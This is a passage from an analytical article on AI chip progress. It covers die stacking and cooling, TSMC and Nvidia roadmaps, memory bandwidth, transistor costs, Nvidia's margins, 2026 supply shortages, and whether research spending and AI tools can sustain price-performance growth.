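| Two dies side by side | 1,200 W | 1,600 mm² | 0.75 | 38 °C |
| The same dies stacked | 1,200 W | 800 mm² | 1.50 | 75 °C |
| Stacked, at half power | 600 W | 800 mm² | 0.75 | 38 °C |
| One logic die over a 100 W memory die | 700 W | 800 mm² | 0.88 | 44 °C |

With coolant at 40 °C, the stack at full power would reach 115 °C, which is too hot for most processors. The lower die would get even hotter, because its heat has to pass through the upper one.

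Halving each die's power solves the heat problem but slows the die. At a fixed voltage, the clock speed would have to fall by half, so the two dies together would be no faster than one. If the designer could lower the voltage in proportion to the clock speed, power would fall with the cube of the speed. Each die could then run at 79 percent of full speed, and the stack would be 1.6 times as fast as one die. Even then, the stack would do 21 percent less work per square millimetre of silicon than the same dies running side by side at full speed.

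Many designs therefore use the lower die for memory, which produces less heat. TSMC calls heat inside stacked chips a "critical issue" and is testing thin films of aluminium nitride to spread it. These films conduct up to 100 watts per metre per degree, compared with about 1.4 for silicon dioxide, a common insulator in chips.

Better cooling also helps, but ordinary chips are already using up the extra capacity. Based on unofficial power figures, Rubin produces 1.1 to 1.4 watts of heat per mm² with its dies side by side, up to almost twice as much as the B200.

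### TSMC's 50-fold target

TSMC's plans for larger packages extend to 2029. The table combines its own announcement with the figures from Tom's Hardware and Nenni.

| Year | Package size (reticles) | Compute dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 2026 | 5.5 | – | up to 12 |
| 2027 | 9.5 | – | 12 |
| 2028 | 14 | about 10, or 20 if stacked | 20 |
| 2029 | over 14 | 24, stacked | 24 |
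| 2029, wafer-sized system | 40 | – | 64 |

A package of 14 reticles covers about 12,000 mm², slightly more than a compact disc. Placed side by side, 24 full-size dies would need almost 20,000 mm², so they have to be stacked at least two high. Intel also plans packages of more than 12 reticles by 2028.

At the SEMICON Taiwan trade fair in September 2026, TSMC's April Li said that stacking and larger packages would raise the computing performance of whole systems to 50 times its 2024 level by 2029, according to *TSMC*, a TrendForce news item about the talk. That would be growth of 119 percent a year. The 50-fold figure is close to the 48-fold increase in transistors that the company presented at the same event, but it isn't in TSMC's April announcement.

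The 48 is 12 times four. The 2029 package has 24 compute dies instead of two, and moving from N7 to A14 makes each die about four times as dense. But N7 was an old node by 2024, when Nvidia was already making Blackwell on a version of N5. The next table repeats the calculation starting from Blackwell. Its power estimates are based on TSMC's figures for each node and assume that circuits run at the same speed.

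| Change from 2024 to 2029 | From two N7 dies (TSMC) | From Blackwell's two dies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of compute dies | 12 times | 12 times |
| Logic density | 4 times | 2.4 times |
| Compute transistors | 48 times | 28 times |
| Work per watt | 4 times | 2.9 times |
| Power | 12 times | 10 times |

In both cases, the number of dies contributes far more than better transistors do. Starting from Blackwell, the improvement per unit of silicon is only 2.4 times. The underlying growth is about 11 percent a year, because N5 entered production in 2020 and A14 is due in 2028, although it looks like 19 percent a year when spread over the five years. The package would use roughly 12 kilowatts. Heise's *TSMC* likewise reports that the company expects accelerator power to increase many times over by 2030.

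Cooling twelve kilowatts might be possible. Twelve stacks of two full-size dies would cover about 10,000 mm² and produce around 1.2 watts per mm², similar to Rubin. Because A14 circuits use less energy, they could be stacked in pairs without producing much more heat per unit of area than today's hottest chips. The lower die would still be hard to cool. If designers use the lower dies for memory, Tom's Hardware suggests counting only 24 times as many compute transistors.

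The target is for the largest possible package, and ordinary products will probably be much smaller. Li also said AI packages might contain more than a trillion transistors by 2030 (Taipei Times, 2026). Rubin already has 336 billion, so a trillion would be only three times as many, or growth of 31 percent a year. A package with 28 times as many transistors as Blackwell would have almost six trillion.

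A Tom's Hardware journalist roughly estimates that a package with 24 stacked dies and 24 memory stacks will cost about ten times as much as a high-end package of the mid-2020s. This may be too low, because the package would contain 12 times as many compute dies, made on a more expensive node.

### Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra and Feynman

Nvidia originally planned to give each Rubin Ultra package, due in 2027, four compute dies instead of Rubin's two, and a terabyte of memory. A new rack, called Kyber, would hold 144 packages, or 576 dies. According to DatacenterDynamics, Nvidia said in 2025 that this rack would be 14 times as fast as the GB300 rack at 4-bit arithmetic and would use 600 kilowatts.

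The GB300 rack has 144 dies, so more silicon would have contributed a factor of 4 and faster dies a factor of 3.5. Rubin already included the gain from faster dies. At 100 petaFLOP/s for four dies, each Rubin Ultra die would have matched a Rubin die on Nvidia's headline figure, which depends on skipping zeros. Rubin Ultra would therefore have doubled Rubin's speed per package without increasing peak speed per square millimetre.

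Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, reported that Nvidia had dropped the four-die package for a two-die design because of manufacturing concerns. A week later, James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, wrote that problems with the large circuit board in the middle of the rack had delayed it to 2028. Both articles rely on unofficial information. If they are right, even the largest chip designer can't add silicon to its packages as quickly as TSMC's roadmap would allow.

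Feynman, due in 2028, will be Nvidia's first product with stacked GPU dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). Jon Peddie Research reports that Nvidia will make it on TSMC's A16 node, which enters production in 2027. Rubin arrived three years after its node, so Nvidia would shorten the gap to about one year. If density grows 7 to 9 percent a year, using a node two years sooner makes a chip 14 to 19 percent denser than it would otherwise have been. Nvidia can shorten the gap only once, because it can't use a node before TSMC produces it.

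### When arithmetic waits for data

Extra FLOP/s are useless while a chip is waiting for data. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, stored as 8-bit numbers, and uses all of them for every token. Rubin reads 22 terabytes a second, so it needs 4.5 milliseconds to read the model once. Each token takes about 200 billion arithmetic operations, which Rubin can do in 0.011 milliseconds. With one user, the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time, and doubling their speed would make almost no difference.

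The chip can read the model once to produce a token for each of many users. In this example, it would need to serve about 400 users at once to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) explain in *Nvidia* why this is harder with real models. Many models consist of separate parts called experts and send each token to only a few of them, so each reading of an expert serves fewer tokens. The chip also has to read the stored results of each user's earlier text, which other users can't share.

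According to Li, data movement accounts for up to 60 percent of system activity, and accelerators are in use less than 40 percent of the time. If a chip computes 40 percent of the time and waits for data the other 60 percent, doubling its arithmetic speed makes the whole job 1.25 times as fast, while doubling the speed of data movement makes it 1.43 times as fast.

Slow data movement could hold back a chip even if its arithmetic speed meets the 25 percent target. If arithmetic speed grew 25 percent a year for a decade and data movement didn't improve, the job would get only 4.5 percent faster a year on average. If data movement sped up by 19 percent a year, the rate at which memory bandwidth grew in Epoch AI's data, the job would get 21 percent faster a year.

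| Growth per year | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 (16-bit) | 62% | 23% |
| H100 to Rubin, 16-bit | 42% | 60% |
| H100 to Rubin, 8-bit | 72% | 60% |
| TSMC's largest packages, 2024–2029 (projected) | 117% (transistors) | 102% |

Bandwidth has nearly caught up with arithmetic in the latest chips. But TSMC projects that by 2029 a package will have 48 times as many transistors and 34 times as much bandwidth, so bandwidth per transistor would fall by about 30 percent.

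### Faster memory, SRAM chips and optical links

The bandwidth of an HBM stack is the number of data lines multiplied by the speed of each. HBM3 has 1,024 lines at 6.4 gigabits a second, which gives about 0.8 terabytes a second. HBM4, used in Rubin, has twice as many lines and runs each faster, for about 2.75 terabytes a second per stack. The next version, HBM4E, reaches 4 terabytes a second in a preview by the memory maker SK Hynix, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (2026).

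TSMC's target requires much faster memory than that. Going from 8 stacks to 24 triples the bandwidth, and the rest of the increase has to come from making each stack about 11 times as fast as HBM3, or roughly 9 terabytes a second. TSMC expects to reach that speed with more data lines and an advanced logic die at the bottom of each stack, which can send data faster than circuits made in a memory factory.

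Memory makers can also build taller stacks, but this adds capacity, not bandwidth, because the number of data lines stays the same. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reports that Nvidia plans to save money by using stacks of eight memory dies in Rubin Ultra instead of 12. With the same type of die, the chip would lose a third of its capacity but could keep all of its bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes tests with as little as 192 gigabytes, less than a fifth of the terabyte originally planned.

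Some chips avoid HBM by keeping the whole model in SRAM. Nvidia licensed one such design from Groq for $20 billion. The current version, the LP30, has 500 megabytes of SRAM on a die close to the reticle limit and does 1.2 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits. That is about 60 percent of the H100's speed from a similar amount of silicon, because SRAM takes up so much of the die. A rack of 256 LP30s holds 128 gigabytes, barely enough for the 100-billion-parameter model above.

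Patel and colleagues conclude that such chips produce tokens very quickly but cost too much to serve many users on their own. Nvidia plans to combine them with GPUs, which would store each user's earlier text while the Groq chips run the experts. The combination could generate text much faster for customers who pay extra for speed, but it lowers peak FLOP/s per dollar.

Groq's chips also show how little a new process can add when the design stays much the same. The first version, from 2020, was made on a 14-nanometre process, had 230 megabytes of SRAM and did 0.75 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. The LP30 has a very similar layout but is made on a 4-nanometre process. Over six years, arithmetic speed rose 1.6-fold, or about 8 percent a year, and memory rose 2.2-fold, or about 14 percent a year.

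Optical links can improve the connections between packages and racks. Today, a separate module at the edge of a circuit board turns electrical signals into light. Co-packaged optics puts this converter inside the package, so the electrical signal travels only a short distance. TSMC expects its first version, which enters production in 2026, to be twice as energy-efficient as a separate module, with a tenth of the delay. Nenni reports up to 10 times the efficiency and as little as a twentieth of the delay, probably for later versions closer to the processor.

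Nvidia uses copper wherever it can. Patel and colleagues expect it to keep using copper links within racks through the Feynman generation, and to use optical links to connect up to eight racks so that 1,152 GPU packages can work together. They warn that this plan could easily change, because the 1,152-package system is still years away. Better links would let large groups of chips spend less time waiting for one another, but the links use little power, which limits the energy savings. If optical links took 5 percent of a data centre's power, making them ten times as efficient would save 4.5 percent of the total.

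## What prices, profit margins and research spending do to the rate

A chip's price can change a lot while the chip stays the same. Suppose a chip costs C dollars to make and the seller's gross margin is m, meaning the share of the price left after paying for production. The price is then C / (1 − m), so

performance per dollar = (performance / C) × (1 − m)

Engineers can improve the first factor, but the second depends on competition and on how much buyers will pay. A chip that costs $6,000 to make sells for $30,000 at a margin of 80 percent and for $15,000 at 60 percent, so that drop in margin would double performance per dollar without any engineering. The manufacturing cost, C, also includes other companies' margins, because Nvidia buys its silicon from TSMC and its memory from outside manufacturers.

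### What a transistor costs

Several charts show the cost per transistor flat or rising since the 28-nanometre node of about 2012. The chart in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review comes from a 2019 talk by Qualcomm's Steve Mollenkopf, so it is weak evidence about the nodes that current AI chips use. *Cost of transistors* relies on a 2020 chart from the chip designer Marvell, in which wafer prices rise faster than density after 28 nanometres. Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops stacked chips, predicted the stall in 2014. He quotes a 2023 talk in which Google's Milind Shah also placed the stall at 28 nanometres.

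Using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), Constantin reports that costs stopped falling in 2011 and have since risen to $2.16 on 3-nanometre nodes, but does not give a unit. Charts of this kind often show the cost of 100 million gates, or about 400 million transistors. If this one does, a billion transistors would cost $5.40. If the $2.16 is instead for a billion transistors, it may not be an increase at all, as Apple's costs suggest.

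Apple paid $5,000 per wafer for its A7 phone chip in 2013 and $18,000 for the recent A18 Pro, according to supply-chain sources quoted in TechSpot. The price per square millimetre rose from $0.07 to $0.25, but the number of transistors per chip rose from one billion to 20 billion. Apple's phone chips measured 80 to 125 mm² throughout, according to Notebookcheck. A billion transistors therefore cost $5.60 to $8.80 in 2013 and $1.00 to $1.60 on the A18 Pro, before counting defects. If the two dies were the same size, the cost fell 5.6-fold in 11 years, and transistors per dollar grew 17 percent a year.

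Phone chips are small, so defects ruin few of them, and Apple buys them in enormous volume. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* argued in 2022 that cost per transistor was still falling at 5 and 3 nanometres, but only for such large buyers. A set of masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, cost over $10 million at 7 nanometres and was heading towards $40 million at 3. A $40 million set adds $40 to the cost of each chip if the buyer makes a million, and $4,000 if it makes 10,000.

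The IBS estimates also have a mixed record. According to Cadence, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM pointed out that the graphs of rising costs then in circulation all came from one IBS model. IBS had projected in 2012 that gates would cost more at 20, 16 and 14 nanometres, but IBS's Jones (2015) predicted lower costs at 10 nanometres in *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*. The firm's estimate for designing a 16- or 14-nanometre chip fell from about $310 million to $106 million, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

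Wafer prices are a more direct check on recent nodes. The next table combines the estimates in HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* with TSMC's advertised densities. The N2 price is an IBS forecast reported in Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*.

| Move | Wafer price | Cost per transistor, logic only | Cost per transistor, mixed chip |
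|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | $10,000 to $16,000 | −13% | – |
| N5 to N3E | $16,000 to $18,000–20,000 | −22% to −30% | −4% to −13% |
| N3E to N2 | $20,000 to $30,000 | +25% | +30% |

The first two rows may be too favourable. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, put N5's real gain in logic density at 52 percent instead of the advertised 84, which would turn the 13 percent saving into a 5 percent increase. They also expected N3E wafers to cost 35 percent more than N5 wafers. A typical chip would then get no more transistors per dollar, and the densest logic would get about 15 percent more, which they called the weakest gain from a major node in over 50 years.

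The increase at N2 looks more certain, because factories have become so expensive. By IBS's estimates, a factory that can start 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion for 2-nanometre chips and $20 billion for 3-nanometre ones. If the owner writes the factory off over five years at full output, it adds $9,300 to the cost of each 2-nanometre wafer and $6,700 to each 3-nanometre one.

Bajarin (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for large AI dies in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*. In his model, the cost of a billion transistors rises from about $5.40 on N5 to about $11 on A16, an increase of 11 percent a year between 2020 and 2027. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures. He attributes the increase partly to low yields on very large dies, and partly to new transistor structures and backside power, which make much of the older equipment useless.

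The cost per transistor therefore probably kept falling slowly until N3, at least for large buyers, and is now rising. Most of that increase has not yet affected accelerator costs, because Rubin still uses N3.

### How price-performance rose anyway

The next table applies the identity from the first section to Nvidia's chips at 16-bit precision, to show what made up for expensive silicon. It uses the prices given earlier and 15.3 billion transistors for the P100.

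| | P100 to H100 (2016–2022) | H100 to GB200 (2022–2024) | GB300 to Rubin (2025–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 3.9 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Speed per transistor | 10 times | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| Silicon per dollar | 0.32 times | 1.7 times | 0.5–0.7 times |
| Speed per dollar | 13 times | 2.1 times | 0.7–1.1 times |

Buyers got only 1.3 times as many transistors per dollar with the H100 as with the P100 six years earlier. Nearly all of the gain in performance per dollar came from matrix units, which increased the work done per transistor tenfold.

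The GB200's transistors do no more 16-bit work than the H100's and are only slightly denser. Two-thirds of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from Nvidia charging about $24 per square millimetre of silicon instead of $39. Epoch AI's estimate of 49 percent growth a year depends mostly on the switch to this generation, so much of that growth came from Nvidia's pricing.

With Rubin, density rose by half, but if the estimates of rack prices are right, the price per square millimetre also rose by at least 40 percent, which cancelled most or all of the gain. The same engineering progress can therefore double what buyers get for their money in one generation and add little or nothing in the next.

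### Where the money for a B200 goes

Nvidia can change its price per square millimetre so freely because silicon is a very small part of the price. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost. The last column assumes a price of $35,000, the midpoint of the reported $30,000 to $40,000 range.

| Part | Cost | Share of production cost | Share of price |
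|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% | 8% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 3% |
| Parts lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% | 3% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% | 3% |
| Other components (remainder) | $500 | 8% | 1% |
| Nvidia's gross margin | $28,600 | – | 82% |

To estimate the cost of the dies, Epoch AI assumes $17,000 for a wafer and a yield of around 60 percent. A wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 mm², so about 39 of them work and each costs roughly $440. The estimate for failed packages is much less certain, at $420 to $1,700, because Epoch AI could only narrow the packaging yield to between 65 and 95 percent.

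If TSMC doubled the price of the logic, a B200 would cost $900 more to make, or less than 3 percent of its selling price. Buyers might therefore barely notice Bajarin's doubling in the cost per transistor, as long as Nvidia absorbed it or passed on only the extra $900. If Nvidia kept its margin at 82 percent instead, it would have to raise the price by about $4,900.

Memory costs more than logic, and its share of component costs is growing. Epoch AI estimates that across the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, memory rose from 52 percent of component costs in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while logic stayed near 13 or 14 percent. These companies spent about $52 billion on components in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, according to the quarterly figures behind Epoch AI's price-performance estimate. Components were roughly a quarter of what buyers paid,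 although the two totals cover slightly different chips.

Only part of the gross margin is profit. It also pays for chip design, software and sales, and these costs don't shrink when a competitor cuts prices. Nvidia's margin for the whole company is about 73 percent. Most Blackwell chips are sold inside servers and racks whose other parts probably earn a lower margin than the chips, which would reduce the company-wide figure.

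### What lower margins would add

In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimated that avoidable margins make up at most 60 percent of the cost of a complete training system. He put that cost at about $49,000 per H100, including networking and buildings, with $33,800 going to the server. He assumed that up to 90 percent of the server's price could be margin, which is about $30,000, or roughly 60 percent of the total.

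If the whole 60 percent vanished, buyers would pay 40 cents for what now costs a dollar, so the same money would buy 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as much. Progress at 25 percent a year takes ln 2.5 / ln 1.25 = 4.1 years to produce the same gain. Nesov later estimated that Nvidia's margin is only about 25 percent of the cost of a data centre, which would make the gain much smaller.

The 25 percent claim is about the price of the chip alone, and margins make up a larger share of that price. The lower rows of the table use the B200's cost of $6,400 and price of $35,000.

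| What happens | Gain for buyers | Equal to progress at 25% a year | Added per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of data-centre cost vanishes | 1.3 times | 1.3 years | 3% |
| 60% of system cost vanishes | 2.5 times | 4.1 years | 10% |
| Chip margin falls from 82% to 65% | 1.9 times | 2.9 years | 7% |
| Chip margin falls from 82% to 50% | 2.7 times | 4.5 years | 11% |
| Chip margin falls to zero | 5.5 times | 7.6 years | 19% |

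If profit margins fell to 50 percent over a decade, performance per dollar for buyers would improve by 25 percent a year during that time, even if engineering improved performance per dollar of production cost by only 13 percent a year. After that, the buyer's rate would drop back to 13 percent.

The fourfold gain that Dean forecasts from lower margins would cut the price of a B200 to $8,750 and the chip's margin to 27 percent, leaving $2,350 per chip for design, software and everything else. Buyers could therefore hope for little more than a fourfold gain.

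A small change in a high profit margin can also have a large effect on how much hardware buyers get for their money. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the H100's gross margin above 85 percent, while Epoch AI puts the B200's at about 80 percent. A fall from 85 to 80 percent raises the share of the price that covers hardware from 15 to 20 percent, so buyers get a third more hardware per dollar. The two estimates come from different analysts, but a change of this size could explain a good part of the drop in Nvidia's price per square millimetre.

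### Whether margins will fall

Google and Amazon already avoid most of Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, and the total computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Google and Broadcom have also begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, who can now use this alternative to bargain with Nvidia.

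Another participant in the discussion of Nesov's post expected Nvidia's margins to mostly disappear by 2030, which would make data centres with its chips 30 to 60 percent cheaper. Nesov agreed that TPUs were credible competitors, but he doubted that the margin would fall to zero.

Competition lowers prices only if the competitors can make more chips. TPUs need the same advanced wafers, packaging and memory as Nvidia's GPUs, all of which are scarce. A TPU that takes the place of a GPU on TSMC's production lines does little to relieve the shortage that lets Nvidia charge so much. Bajarin expects Nvidia's gross margin to stay in the mid-70s percent, with demand for its GPUs visible into 2027 or 2028.

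Nvidia's margin could also shrink without benefiting buyers, because its suppliers can raise prices. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) list memory makers, cloud companies and AI developers, along with Nvidia, among those who might capture the gains from Rubin. If the price of memory doubled, a B200 would cost about $9,300 to make, not counting the increased cost of packaging losses. If Nvidia kept its selling price the same, its margin would fall from 82 to 73 percent, and the extra money would go to the memory makers.

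Margins this high will probably fall within the next ten years, since they give every large buyer a reason to design its own chips. But they may not start falling until supply catches up with demand.

### The shortages of 2026

In 2025 the shortage was mainly in memory and packaging. The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) quotes a Micron executive who called the shortage the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years.

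Wafers were also in short supply by mid-2026. Rißka reports in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June that the company would be unable to meet demand for years. TSMC is converting factories from N5 to N3 and adding N3 capacity at an existing site, although until recently it built new capacity almost entirely for new nodes. Design & Reuse cites media reports that TSMC would raise prices for its most advanced nodes by 5 to 10 percent from 2026.

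High-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers per bit as ordinary memory, so making more of it reduces the supply for phones and computers. Ordinary memory prices have risen steeply as a result. Epoch AI notes that Meta raised its planned capital spending for 2026 by $10 billion, citing higher component prices as one reason.

The shortage also affected developers who rent chips. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, user nl quoted a SemiAnalysis report in March 2026 that rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and were almost two generations old. SemiAnalysis had asked every specialised cloud company it knew for a small cluster and found that customers had already reserved everything. A chip's rental price normally falls as better chips arrive. When it rises, developers get less computation per dollar from the same hardware than they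 did the year before.

The 25 percent claim starts in 2026, when the shortage may already have raised chip prices. If chips are 30 percent more expensive than they would otherwise be, and prices return to normal by 2036, the fall in prices alone adds 2.7 percent a year to measured growth. If the shortage lasts or gets worse, buyers lose that gain, and growth could be close to zero in the first years of the decade.

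### Research spending and Todd's objection

Benjamin Todd objected to Nesov that chip progress depends on growing research budgets. He thought a steady rate of improvement takes exponentially more spending and researcher time, and that most of the extra money would have to come from sales of AI chips. If those sales levelled off, he thought, gains in hardware efficiency might drop to nearly zero.

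The best-known evidence that Moore's law has required increasing research effort is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. That number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity, the growth rate of transistor counts divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by almost 7 percent a year.

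Those 43 years contained about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. To estimate what would happen if research stopped growing, suppose that price-performance now doubles every 3.1 years, which is 25 percent a year, and that each doubling still takes 14 percent more research than the last.

| Research effort after 2026 | Gain by 2036 | Average growth per year |
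|---|---|---|
| Grows 4.4% a year | 9.3 times | 25% |
| Stays constant | 7 times | 22% |
| Falls by half at once | 2.9 times | 11% |

If research stays constant, the first doubling takes 3.1 years, the second 3.6 and the third 4.1. Progress slows but stays well above zero over ten years. Todd's conclusion is therefore too strong if the historical relationship holds, though a rate that starts at exactly 25 percent would fall below the threshold even with constant research.

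Since 2014, density has grown more slowly although the industry has spent far more on research, which suggests that each doubling is now more than 14 percent harder than the last. If each were 40 percent harder, constant research would give about 18 percent growth a year.

Nesov replied that the research paid for by this decade's boom has not yet had its full effect. If spending drives progress, the 2030s could be a good decade for chip progress even with flat budgets. He also expected the adoption of AI to keep spending on computation growing for many years. The delay between research and results supports a forecast to 2036 more than one to 2050, since the benefits of the boom would eventually run out.

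Todd also acknowledged that phones and other products might pay for enough research to keep transistors improving. The 2025 figures support this, since only a small share of advanced logic went into AI chips and most of the customers who paid for TSMC's newest factories were making something else. But Bajarin thinks that without AI, the rising cost per transistor would have drastically slowed the newest nodes, because few other buyers can justify the price. TSMC's separate roadmap for AI chips also suggests that future nodes will depend more on AI spending than N3 did.

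### Whether AI can speed up chip research

AI could replace some of the missing researchers. In the calculation above, keeping growth at 25 percent a year until 2036 takes 54 percent more research effort than in 2026. If budgets stayed flat, AI tools would have to make chip researchers about 1.5 times as productive by 2036. Many forecasts of AI's effect on research are well above that.

The published results in chip design are useful but small. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an AI system that repeatedly rewrites programs, tests the new versions and keeps the best ones. The system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked, though the standard design software also found this saving at a later stage. The system's larger success was in software, which doesn't affect a chip's peak speed.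 It made an important program for training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster and cut total training time by 1 percent.

Design tools can also save time. According to SemiAnalysis, the largest cost in developing a chip is checking that the design works. Intel switched on the first version of its Ice Lake server chip in December 2018 but reached volume production only in the second half of 2021, after six revisions. Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had gone through 12 versions by mid-2022. Nvidia often gets from a first version to volume production in less than a year because it simulates and tests its designs extensively.

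AI that finds errors before the first wafer is made would help slower companies most, and could make it easier for them to compete with Nvidia. The leading designs would benefit less from the added speed. If every new accelerator arrived one year sooner, buyers would stay one year ahead of the old schedule. At 25 percent a year, that is a one-time gain of 25 percent, or about 2 percent a year over a decade. For a lasting increase in the rate, AI would also have to find more improvements per generation.

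Manufacturing research is harder to accelerate, because engineers have to build test wafers and measure them. A revised design takes a few months to manufacture and package, however quickly it was produced. If such physical work takes up half of all chip research time and AI makes the other half three times as fast, research overall becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 3) = 1.5 times as fast, which would just meet the requirement for 25 percent. If physical work takes up three-quarters of the time, even instant design would make research only a third faster.
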